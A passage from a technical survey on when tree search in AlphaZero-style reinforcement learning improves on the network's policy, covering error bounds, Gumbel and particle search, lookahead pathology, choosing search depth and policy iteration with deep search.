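Taking one action from π can therefore cost up to 2e. If D is the largest amount by which V^π falls below V^p in any state, then D ≤ 2e + γD, by the same reasoning as for the loss bound. Hence

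V^π(s) ≥ V^p(s) − 2e/(1 − γ).

A task with one state shows that this bound is tight. One action gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, the other gives nothing, and γ is 0.99. The prior always takes the first action, so its value is 10, and the true action values under it are 10 and 9.9. If the first estimate is 0.05 too low and the second is 0.05 too high, both are 9.95. A search that always breaks this tie in favor of the second action earns nothing, so it loses 10, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.99).

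In an undiscounted task with N decisions, performance can decline by at most 2Ne, where e is the error. Like the loss bound, this bound is vacuous in Go unless e is below 1/75.

Errors matter only where the two policies differ. If π moves at most a share δ of the prior's probability to other actions in any state, the largest possible decline shrinks to 2eδ/(1 − γ). A program that knows e can also rule out a decline. If the network alone would play its most probable move, the program keeps that move unless the estimate for another is more than 2e higher. A gap that large means the other move is better, so the exact theorem applies. This rule misses small improvements.

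The most direct way to estimate Q^p is to play out games with p itself. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), first published in the 1990s, does this for each action and picks the one with the best average result. With a correct simulator the averages have no systematic error, but getting accurate averages takes many games. With 20 legal moves and results between −1 and +1, about 8,500 games for each move are enough to bring every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 99.9 per cent probability.

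AlphaZero avoids this computation by using V̂ at the leaves. But it trains V̂ on the results of games played with search, so even a perfectly trained V̂ can differ from V^p.

### What the visit counts optimize

Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve an optimization problem that balances the search's action values against the prior. Take a node with |A| actions and N visits, N(a) of them to action a. Give each action one extra visit to avoid dividing by zero, and write

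π̂(a) = (1 + N(a))/(|A| + N) and λ_N = c√N/(|A| + N).

The PUCT score of action a is then q(a) + λ_N p(a)/π̂(a). The visit distribution π̂ follows the policy π̄, defined as the distribution y that maximizes

Σ y(a) q(a) − λ_N Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)).

The first sum is the average value of y according to the search. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and y, which is zero if they are equal and grows as they move apart. The solution is

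π̄(a) = λ_N p(a)/(α − q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Choosing y = p makes the penalty zero, so the maximum is at least Σ p q. The policy π̄ therefore satisfies Σ π̄ q ≥ Σ p q, which is the condition for approximate improvement.

λ_N rises until N reaches |A| and then falls, eventually roughly in proportion to 1/√N, although Grill and colleagues describe it as decreasing in N. With c = 1 and the 362 possible actions in Go, λ_N peaks at 0.026 after 362 simulations, then falls to 0.024 after 800 and 0.010 after 10,000.

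The visit counts follow π̄ because of how PUCT chooses. Substituting the formula for π̄ turns the score into

α + λ_N p(a) (1/π̂(a) − 1/π̄(a)).

Both distributions add up to 1, so at least one action has no more than its share of visits under π̄, and its score is at least α. The action with the highest score must then also have no more than its share. If π̄ stayed fixed, no action could exceed its share by more than one visit, or 1/(|A| + N). An action can fall short only by as much as the others exceed their shares, so

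|π̂(a) − π̄(a)| ≤ (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N).

In a real search, π̄ changes because the values q change with each simulation, and λ_N changes even when they do not. The bound is also large at ordinary search sizes. For Go's 362 actions, it is 0.31 after 800 simulations and 0.18 after 1,600. Shifting 0.31 of probability from a winning move to a losing one lowers the average result by 0.62, so the bound could not establish an improvement in Go even if π̄ were fixed.

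Grill and colleagues also replaced π̂ with π̄ in a scaled-down MuZero, using it to search, choose actions and train the network. On Ms. Pacman this helped greatly with 5 simulations per move, but from about 24 simulations the two versions reached comparable scores. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training on π̄, while with 50 most of it came from using π̄ inside the search. On four simulated control tasks, the new version scored 644 points against the original's 533 on one and finished within 16 points of the original on the other three.

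### A search that makes play worse

Visit counts can fail to improve on the network even if every action value the search finds is exact. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The prior assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the network alone gets 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most likely actions finds that both are worth 0, so choosing either of them gives 0.

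AlphaZero's own rule makes the same choice. It counts the value of an unvisited action as 0, so at first only the bonuses differ. If the first visit goes to the likeliest action, its bonus then falls to half, in proportion to 0.5/2 = 0.25. The second action, with 0.3, comes next. With PUCT's constant at 1.25, the search continues as follows:

| Simulations | Visits | Value if chosen in proportion to visits | Value of the most visited action |
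|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0 or 1 (tie) |
| 6 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.50 | 1 |

Search is worse than the network alone up to the third simulation, or up to the fourth if the program plays the most visited action. In Go, which has hundreds of actions, search can remain worse for many more simulations.

During training, AlphaZero adds noise to the prior, which sometimes leads the search to try the third action. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this does not ensure improvement either, because noise can make an already optimal network play worse.

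### Sampling the actions to search

Their remedy, Gumbel AlphaZero, samples the actions to search at random from the prior p. For each action a, the program draws a number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to log p(a). The action with the highest sum is an exact random sample from p. Taking the n highest sums gives n different actions, sampled without replacement.

The program visits these n actions, learns their values, and plays the one with the highest

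g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a)),

where σ is any increasing function. It has to use the same random numbers g(a) in both steps.

To prove the improvement, let A be the action with the highest g + log p, and B the action that the program plays. A is always among the visited actions, so B's total is at least as high as A's. But B's g + log p is no higher than A's, so σ(q(B)) must be at least σ(q(A)), and therefore q(B) is at least q(A). This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so the average value of B is at least that of A. Because A is a sample from p, its average value is that of the network alone.

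In the example with two simulations, the third action has a 0.49 probability of being one of the two sampled. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program plays that action whenever it is sampled, so its average result is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the network alone. With a single simulation, the program plays a sample from the prior and averages 0.2.

### Sequential halving

When one visit gives only a noisy estimate of an action's value, the program must also decide how to divide its simulations among the actions. PUCT comes from a theory in which the quality of every try matters, but at the root only the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues therefore use sequential halving, which splits the budget equally across several rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining actions after each one.

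With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, the search has four rounds. All 16 actions get 3 visits each, the best 8 get 6 more, the best 4 get 12 more, and the last two get about 25 more. The program compares actions by g + log p + σ(q) throughout. In Go and chess, σ scales q to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by 50 plus the highest visit count. This multiplier is about 96 at the end of the search, so a difference of 0.05 in scaled value changes the odds between two actions by a factor of about 120.

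The proof that search improves the policy assumes exact values. When the values are noisy, sequential halving may drop an action because its estimated value happened to be too low, and may then choose a worse one.

### Training on actions that the search did not visit

The network also needs a training target for all actions, including those without a visit. Gumbel AlphaZero fills the gaps with v = Σ p q, the value of following the prior, and calls the result completed action values. The target is

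π(a) ∝ p(a) w(a), with w(a) = exp(σ(completed value of a)).

Danihelka and colleagues prove that this target is also at least as good as the prior. Write w₀ = exp(σ(v)) for the weight of an unvisited action. A visited action has a weight above w₀ only if its value is above v, and a weight below w₀ only if its value is below v. The product (w(a) − w₀)(q(a) − v) is therefore never negative, and it is zero for unvisited actions. Averaging over the prior gives

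Σ p w (q − v) ≥ w₀ Σ p (q − v) = 0.

Dividing by Σ p w shows that Σ π q is at least v.

In the three-action example, suppose the search visits only the first two actions, and σ multiplies values by 51. Both visited actions are worth less than the correct v of 0.2, so the target moves nearly all probability to the unvisited third action. The target is then worth almost 1.

This depends on knowing v, which the program must estimate without the values of the unvisited actions. If it puts v at −0.1, the visited actions look better than average, and the target gives the third action a probability of only 0.0015. Training on this target would make the network worse. Danihelka and colleagues reduce such errors by mixing the value network's estimate with the average value of the visited actions, weighted by the prior. In 9×9 Go, this worked better than the network's estimate alone.

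### Experiments with 2 to 200 simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained programs for 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move, and evaluated all of them with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations. Gumbel MuZero, the version with a learned model, learned reliably even with 2, although the game has 82 possible actions. Each result comes from two training runs. A training step with 16 simulations took about one eleventh as long as a step with 200.

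With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero on full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero matched AlphaZero in chess. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer simulations, but Gumbel MuZero learned with 2.

These results fit the theory, since the advantage appears where MuZero leaves most actions unvisited. But they measure strength after training, and a program can become stronger overall even if search makes it play worse in some positions. In the Atari game Beam Rider, increasing the factor in σ, which gives the search's values more weight and the prior less, lowered the score. The values are less reliable in this game because the screen does not show everything that matters.

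### Improvement by the search's own values

Each of these proofs shows that Σ π q is at least Σ p q. If q is wrong, the new policy can score higher by this measure and still play worse. Suppose two moves have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the prior plays the first with a probability of 0.9. The network alone is then worth 0.58. If the search overestimates the second move at 0.8, it switches to that move. The policy's value rises from 0.62 to 0.80 under the search's estimates, but its true value falls from 0.58 to 0.40.

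Search can seem to improve play even when the value estimates have no systematic errors. If 16 moves are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the true value. A search that picks the move with that estimate appears to have found a better move, although all 16 are equally good.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) states this limit. Its method searches the same state several times and always keeps the best candidate from the previous round. If the estimates are fixed, the highest one therefore never falls, but the paper calls this "only a candidate-retention guarantee, not monotonic policy improvement". Training can also lose the improvement found by search. If the network represents its policy as a normal distribution over continuous actions, training it on the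 chosen action can widen the distribution as well as move its centre. The paper avoids this by restricting each dimension of the action to a fixed set of values.

A search's values may also reflect better play than the program will produce, because the average for a move includes improved choices further down the tree. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem for this case. If q is the exact action value function of a policy that improves on p, then moving p towards actions with higher q also gives an improved policy. This is true if the program takes one action from the new policy and then follows q's policy, but it can be false if the program follows the new policy throughout.

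For example, suppose one action in state s ends the task with a reward of 0.5 and the other leads to state t, where a good action gives 1 and a bad one gives 0. The prior gives both actions in s equal probability, but it gives the good action in t a probability of only 0.01, so the prior is worth 0.255 from s. Let q be the action values under optimal play, which earns 1 from t. Multiplying each prior probability by e^q and rescaling gives a policy that goes to t with a probability of 0.62 but takes the good action there with a probability of only 0.03. This policy is worth 0.21 from s, less than the prior. A program that searches thoroughly again in t avoids this problem, but a network that learns to imitate the new policy and then plays without search does not.

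*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) proves that additional search never lowers the expected return, averaged over starting states. Its method generates complete trajectories with the current policy and keeps the best one found so far, including the original, so generating more trajectories can't lower the best return. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and the exact value function of the current policy. In a stochastic environment, the best trajectory might have a high return only by luck, and repeating its actions might not reproduce that return.

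### Searching with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo search replaces the tree with a set of simulated paths, called particles, which a graphics processor can extend in parallel. The program samples each particle's actions from the prior. At every step, it multiplies the particle's weight by the action's probability under an improved policy divided by its probability under the prior. It periodically copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. The total weight of the particles that began with an action determines that action's probability at the root.

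In their paper on twice-sequential search, Oren and colleagues prove that the policy this procedure approximates improves on the prior, assuming the true model and exact action values for the prior. The theorem applies to that policy, not to the estimate from a finite number of particles. With few particles the estimate varies widely, and after several rounds of copying, all particles may share the same first action, so further search cannot change the choice.

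Their own method therefore averages the values it finds for each first action and uses sequential halving at the root, doubling the number of particles per action whenever it halves the number of actions. They compared this method, using 4 particles and a depth of 6, with Gumbel AlphaZero at 24 simulations on a set of puzzles, games and simulated robots. It did better or about as well on nearly all of them, though on the Rubik's Cube task it only caught up by the end of training. In these tests it also kept improving with greater depth, while the simpler particle search got worse.

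Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, keep the tree and use particles to explore several paths through it at once. They say that improvement in approximate search values "does not by itself guarantee improvement in true MDP value". Their proofs concern the accuracy of the search. For the simplest version, the average return of the particles is an unbiased estimate of the value of the policy the search is following, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of particles. This assumes an exact deterministic model and independent, unbiased leaf evaluations.

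A neural network violates the last assumption in two ways. First, it returns the same number whenever particles reach the same leaf, so 16 particles at one leaf provide only one evaluation. The full method therefore merges duplicates and makes the choice of paths more random. Second, the network makes systematic errors, which adding particles does not remove. If it overvalues every leaf below an action by 0.1, the estimate for that action stays 0.1 too high.

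Tests on board games, control tasks and puzzles compared the method with two established ways of running MCTS in parallel. It usually gained more from additional parallel particles than they did, and otherwise did about as well. During AlphaZero training with 4 particles, it learned more from each game position than Gumbel search did. When it generated only a quarter as many training positions to offset its extra evaluations, the two performed similarly.

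### Faster search without a proof of improvement

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses the policy π̄ of Grill and colleagues at every node. Its program, RMCTS, divides the simulations at each node in advance, in proportion to the prior, so the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. It then computes π̄ from the leaves up to the root, without using visit counts.

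In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations per move on each side, RMCTS lost to ordinary AlphaZero search by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations, it won by an average of 7.2 discs, and its searches took 0.18 seconds per game instead of 2.3. RMCTS trained networks of the same quality in about a third of the time.

The RMCTS paper does not prove that RMCTS improves on the network, and the three-action example shows that it may not. Suppose the program has two simulations to spend on the actions after evaluating the root. It always visits the first action, then visits either the second, with probability 0.6, or the third, with probability 0.4. It gives unvisited actions a probability of zero. With an exploration constant of 1, its average result is 0.28, better than the network's 0.2. With a constant of 3, it stays closer to the prior among the visited actions, and its average falls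 to 0.18, below the network's.

### Allowing for uneven accuracy

Gumbel AlphaZero trusts all its action values at a node equally, although some come from many visits and others from one. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give each action its own degree of trust. Let Â(a) = q(a) − Σ p q be the estimated advantage of action a over the prior, and s(a)² the variance of its error. The new policy is

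π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Â(a)/η(a)), with η(a) = β(1 + s(a)²/τ²),

where β sets how closely the policy follows the prior and τ is the typical size of a true advantage. Suppose two actions both have an estimated advantage of 0.2, with β = 0.05 and τ = 0.2. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the rule multiplies the prior probability by about 25 before rescaling. If it is 0.4, the factor is only 2.2.

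They prove that the rule never lowers the average of the estimates, whatever the variances. The proof for completed action values also applies here, because the rule raises an action's weight only if its estimated advantage is positive. They also prove that repeated improvement with this rule converges to optimal play in a finite task with a fixed length. This second result assumes that the errors are independent from round to round and normally distributed around zero, and that their variances are known and shrink to zero. It does not limit how much play can worsen in any one round.

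In 9×9 Go, a program with this rule was 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero after 34 million training frames, averaged over five runs. When both programs' networks had an extra output estimating each action's value, the lead grew to 277 points. The extra output strengthened the program with the new rule but weakened Gumbel AlphaZero, which fits the idea that action values are useful only if the program accounts for their errors.

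The Go program estimates the variances by assuming that each action's variance is inversely proportional to its number of visits. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, but if the network consistently overvalues or undervalues a whole family of positions, more visits lower the estimated variance without making the value estimate more accurate.

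## Choosing the search depth when the value function errs unevenly

The loss bound for exhaustive search, 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ), falls with every extra step of depth, yet programs sometimes play worse when they search deeper. This can happen because ε_v is the largest error over all states, while a network's errors differ greatly between states. A network is usually most accurate in the states its own policy visits, because its training data came from them. A deeper search scores more states outside that set and tends to pick the ones the network overestimates most.

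### How an unbiased estimate misleads the search

Suppose the network alone would follow a usual line of play worth 0.6, which V̂ estimates correctly. Another action leads to ten unusual leaves, each worth 0.3. At each of these leaves, V̂ is off by +0.4 or −0.4, independently and with equal probability, so it gives either 0.7 or −0.1. The search switches to the unusual action if at least one of the ten leaves gets 0.7. The probability that none does is 1/2^10, so the search chooses wrongly with probability above 0.999. It then gets 0.3 less than the network alone would.

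V̂ is right on average at every leaf. The bias comes from taking the maximum, which almost always selects a leaf with an estimated value of 0.7 and a true value of 0.3. The bias grows with the number of unusual leaves, and the expected loss rises from 0.15 with one to 0.225 with two and 0.300 with ten.

All these losses are within the bound. Without discounting, one decision by exhaustive search loses at most 2ε_v, which is 0.8 here. With γ = 0.99, that limit would fall by 1 per cent for each step of depth. The actual loss can still rise with depth while staying within the falling limit.

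Averaging would help in this example. The average of the ten estimates exceeds 0.6 only if at least nine of the errors are positive, which has a probability of 1.1 per cent. MCTS starts near this average but sends more and more simulations towards the leaves with high estimates, so its average drifts towards the maximum unless deeper evaluations correct those estimates. If all ten leaves have the same error, averaging does not help, and both methods choose wrongly half the time.

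### Atari agents that scored lower with search

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues reported this effect in trained agents in *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021). They added exhaustive search, with no further training, to publicly available agents trained with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. The search used an exact Atari simulator, so only the value estimates could be wrong. They tested five games at depths of up to 3 or 4 steps, with 200 episodes for each setting.

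Plain search often scored below the agent without search, and in some games and at some depths it did no better than random play. The drop was largest at depth 1 and in Frostbite, which has 18 actions. One step of lookahead chose the same action as the original agent in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 2 per cent in Frostbite.

For example, in one Breakout position the ball was falling and the agent had to move left to reach it. The network's estimates at the root were highest for moving left, but after one simulated step, the state reached by moving left had the lowest estimates. The agent had rarely made the other moves in such positions during training, and the network overestimated the states that followed them. The search therefore selected moving right.

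To analyse the problem, Hallak and colleagues assume that the errors at the leaves are independent and normally distributed. Their standard deviation is σ_o below the original agent's action and a larger σ_e below all others. With A actions and depth d, the best alternative then gains an unfair advantage of about

γ^d [ √(2 log A) · (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d−1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2 ].

Their correction subtracts this amount from the score of every action except the original agent's. The program cannot observe σ_o and σ_e, so it estimates them from the Bellman errors of the actions at the root. In Breakout, these errors were 1.5 times as large for the other actions as for the agent's own, and in Frostbite they were twice as large.

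Corrected search beat plain search at every depth in four of the five games. In the fifth, Asteroids, plain search was just as useful. Corrected search beat the original agent at depth 1 and more than doubled its score at depth 4, reaching about five times the agent's score in Beam Rider. These results slightly overstate how well the formula works on its own, because the researchers also multiplied the correction by a constant that they tuned.

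The analysis explains why search can hurt, but not why depth 1 was worst. With 18 actions, σ_e twice σ_o and γ = 0.99, the unfair advantage given by the exact version of the formula rises from 3.6σ_o at depth 1 to 4.9σ_o at depth 4. Hallak and colleagues point to a theorem in which the probability of a wrong choice falls with depth, but that theorem covers only the corrected search. A more likely reason is that deeper search counts more real rewards, which the model assumes are uninformative.

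They also trained new agents that used plain search from the start, so that the training data included the states the search favoured. Each agent trained for two days on the same hardware. The first column gives published scores for DQN, the same learning algorithm without search, after a comparable amount of training.

| Game | No search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
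| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Depth 4 beat both depth 1 and no search in every game, although the scores did not rise at every step.

### Lookahead pathology in game trees

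Researchers have known since about 1980 that deeper search can choose worse moves in two-player games, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two kinds of artificial game. In the first, each final position is independently a win or a loss at random. In the second, each move adds +1 or −1 to a running total whose sign decides the winner, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. The program evaluates a position by the share of final positions reachable from it that are wins.

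The table gives the fraction of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, seven moves before the end:

| Search depth | Independent, 2 moves per position | Independent, 5 moves | Correlated, 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With five moves and independent positions, increasing the search depth from 1 to 5 brings the program's play closer to guessing. But at depth 6 it plays perfectly, because the evaluation is exact one move before the end.

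Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, explain how the errors grow. Suppose an evaluation confuses wins and losses with probability 0.1, independently at each position, and the player has two moves. If both moves win, a one-step search misjudges the position only when both evaluations are wrong, which has probability 0.01. If one wins and one loses, the probability is 0.09. If both lose, a single mistake makes the position look won, so the probability is 0.19, and with 30 losing moves it would be 0.96.

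Lookahead increases the error at positions where every move loses. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that any game that both players could win has some sections where deeper search hurts, an effect called pathology. Their modified minimax search tracks the expected error along with the value and stops where searching deeper would increase that error. It chose correct moves more often than ordinary minimax, including in the board game Kalah when pathology was strong.

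Nau also proved that pathology is unavoidable if the number of moves per position is large enough and two conditions hold. Every position must have some chance of receiving the evaluation's highest possible score, and that chance must not depend too much on neighbouring positions. As depth increases, all moves at the root become likely to tie, so the program must choose at random. With five moves per position and an independent 30 per cent chance that each leaf gets the top score, the probability of a five-way tie is at least 40 per cent at depth 2, 66 per cent at depth 4 and 98 per cent at depth 6.

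Real games mostly avoid the pathology of deeper search leading to worse decisions, because a single move seldom changes a position completely, so neighbouring positions have similar values. Early endings also help because the rules score them exactly. Judea Pearl showed that in games like Nau's first kind, deeper search helps only if the evaluation error shrinks by more than half with each extra level. He also showed that adding random early endings to these games removes the pathology.

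Some positions are still pathological, meaning that deeper search leads to worse decisions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such positions in two chess endgames, a modified version of Kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were affected in the chess endgames and 19.7 per cent in the 8-puzzle. Deeper search still helped overall in the chess endgames. Pathology was worst when each position had many moves, neighbouring positions had little similarity and the evaluation could take only a few values.

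### More simulations and worse moves in MCTS

MCTS can play worse with more search even if every evaluation is exact. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied UCT in artificial games where every position is a win or a loss. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and the critical rate is the probability that any other given move loses it. At a critical rate of 1, exactly one move keeps the win.

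In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the position immediately after the right move is won and the one after the wrong move is lost, so exact values separate the moves perfectly. One level below that, all positions after the right move are wins for the player, compared with 50 per cent after the wrong move. The difference halves with each level and is only about 3 percentage points five levels down. A search that explores all branches about equally averages over mostly deep positions, so the two moves look almost the same.

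Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this occurs if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for N simulations. For 100 simulations that is about 330, far above the values that programs normally use, but in their experiments the problem appeared at much lower constants. They ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each setting, drawing evaluations from the distribution of a chess engine's scores for won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations led to worse choices whatever the exploration constant, the number of moves or the source of the evaluations. At 0.9, whether this happened depended on these settings, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

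Using deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish, they estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of sampled chess positions have critical rates above 0.9. This does not mean that AlphaZero's chess is pathological, because the experiments used no learned prior and drew each evaluation independently, whereas a network gives similar positions similar scores. They also kept the critical rate constant throughout each game, while in chess it varies from position to position. The result is compatible with convergence in the limit, because the search error ε_s can rise over the range of simulations that a program can run in practice and fall only later.

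### When depth pays in learned systems

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) tests variations of MuZero's search on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, agents that searched during training but not during play had a median score of 90. Searching during play therefore added about 10 points, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum.

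Limiting the tree to two steps during training made little difference in most tasks, and performance remained reasonable even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but hurt performance in Minipacman, a small maze game.

The researchers then took agents trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move and tested them on seven tasks with up to 625. At 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the original number. Errors in MuZero's learned model may explain part of this, but an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the simulator more than doubled the score but also revealed information that a player cannot see.

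Performance collapsed when breadth-first search replaced MCTS, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to evaluate every action once. An agent that then picked the action with the highest value did much worse than the prior alone. Since MCTS used the same value network without collapsing, the prior must have protected it by steering the search away from actions whose values the network had learned poorly. This protection has limits, since on mazes unlike those in training, MCTS with the exact simulator scored lower with 3,125 simulations than with fewer.

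Search helps far more in chess and Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports 1,658 Elo for a small AlphaZero-style network without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. In 9×9 Go, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that more simulations at play time improved the play of a network trained with a different method, KLENT.

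Lookahead can help even when value estimates are imperfect, though better estimates make it more useful. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compared AlphaZero's value network with a more accurate one in two games, using minimax search without a prior. Both networks improved with deeper search, and the more accurate one remained clearly stronger. Replacing AlphaZero's values with the more accurate network's in MCTS, while keeping the same prior, also reduced errors at every number of simulations tested.

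Considering more actions can also hurt performance. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), search with a learned model improved as the number of candidate actions per node increased to a moderate level, but beyond that performance could fall. The paper suggests that evaluating many candidates increases the influence of errors in the model and the values. This is consistent with the effect of taking a maximum over more leaves.

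Value errors can also make a search miss good moves without inflating its estimates on average. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studied programs that choose teams for multiplayer battle games, in simulated worlds where the researchers knew every team's true value. Replacing the learned values at the leaves with the true ones improved the chosen teams by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 6 in some worlds. The search's own estimates were 0.6 points below the true values of its teams (with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above), so a check for overestimation alone would have missed the loss.

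### A procedure for choosing the depth

The best depth depends on the errors at the leaves that the search reaches, and one can measure those. From a given root, let o be the line that the network alone would follow for H steps, and c the plan that a search to depth H picks. Let e_o and e_c be the errors of V̂ at the ends of the two lines, counted as positive for overestimates. Then

true gain from choosing c = gain in score − γ^H (e_c − e_o).

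In the example with ten unusual leaves and no discounting, the score rises by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.7. The errors are 0.4 for c and 0 for o, so the true gain is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

V* is usually unknown, so the measurement needs a fixed reference policy, such as the program with the longest search that the tester can afford. Errors and gains are then relative to continuing with that policy. For a task with an exact simulator, the procedure is:

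1. Collect root states from games that the program plays at each candidate depth, and pool them. Training games alone may omit states that only the deeper search reaches.
2. Search every root at every candidate depth. For each search, record c, o, their rewards and the values of V̂ at their ends.
3. Play on from both ends with the reference policy, and subtract the discounted results from V̂ to obtain e_c and e_o. Use fresh playouts, because the evaluations that guided the search are too high for the plans it picked.
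4. Average the true gain over the roots for each depth, counting it as zero where c and o are the same. Choose the smallest depth beyond which the average no longer rises by more than the measurement error.
5. Play complete games at this depth and at the depths just above and below it. A program that searches before every move may never finish the plans measured in step 3.

If results lie between −1 and +1 and there are no intermediate rewards, about 6,200 independently sampled roots, with one playout from the end of each of the two lines, are enough to measure the average gain to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer are needed if the two lines often coincide.

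For MCTS, the tester varies the number of simulations instead of the depth. An MCTS score averages over many leaves, so the playouts should start right after the two root actions instead of at the ends of two lines. Nguyen and Ramanujan likewise recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before deployment.

If the gain in score keeps rising with depth while the true gain falls, the search is selecting overestimated leaves. The tester can then reduce the depth, give the prior more weight or apply a penalty like that of Hallak and colleagues. If both gains stay near zero, extra depth only adds computing time.

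A single depth may also waste computation when some states need more search than others. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that first searches one step in every state, then searches deeper only where the result is still far from V*. In a chain of 1,000 states with two actions each, a 10-step search in every state examines about a million leaves per round of policy iteration. The adaptive method progresses equally fast with about 4,000. Its guarantee requires an approximation of V* with a known error, but even without one, the reference playouts in step 3 can show which kinds of state gain from a deeper search.

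## Training the value function on the results of search

The bounds so far take the network as given, but AlphaZero plays games with search, refits the network to the results, and then searches with the new network. The question is whether repeating this loop moves the policy towards the optimum.

The loss bound (2γ^H ε_v + ε_s)/(1 − γ) holds for any V̂, however training produced it, so a guarantee for a finished system does not depend on whether training converges. With a convergence theorem, one could also predict before training that the final policy will be good.

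### Exact policy iteration with deep search

Suppose a program can compute the exact value V^π of its current policy π in every state. It uses V^π as its value function, searches exhaustively to depth H, and adopts the resulting lookahead policy π′. It then computes the value of π′ and repeats. With H = 1, this is ordinary policy iteration.

Each round multiplies the largest possible loss by γ^H. To prove this, let L be the loss of π, and let U = T^(H−1)V^π be the value of acting optimally for H − 1 steps and then following π.

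1. Choosing the best action once and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout, so TV^π ≥ V^π in every state. The operator T preserves this order, so TU ≥ U.
2. The policy π′ is greedy for U, so taking one action from π′ and then collecting U is worth TU, which is at least U. Inserting a further action of π′ before collecting U therefore never lowers the total. With more and more such actions the total approaches V^π′, so V^π′ ≥ TU = T^H V^π.
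3. T^H V^π is within γ^H L of V*, so the loss of π′ is at most γ^H L.

The first two lines also show that π′ is at least as good as π in every state.

If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 100 at the start. Bringing this limit down to 1 takes 459 rounds at depth 1, 92 at depth 5 and 10 at depth 50. Deeper search needs fewer rounds, but each round takes much more computation.

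Board games use γ = 1, so the factor γ^H does not reduce the error, but every game ends. In a one-player task with N decisions, a search of depth H reaches the end from any of the last H decisions, so the first round makes those decisions optimal. The second round uses their exact values to make the previous H decisions optimal, and so on. The whole policy is optimal after N/H rounds, rounded up. With 75 decisions and a depth of 5, this takes 15 rounds.

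### When a training update increases the error

Computing V^π exactly would mean following π to the end from every state. Many programs instead follow it for m steps and then rely on the current network, a practice called bootstrapping. The training target for a state is then

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(m−1) r_(m−1) + γ^m V̂(s_m).

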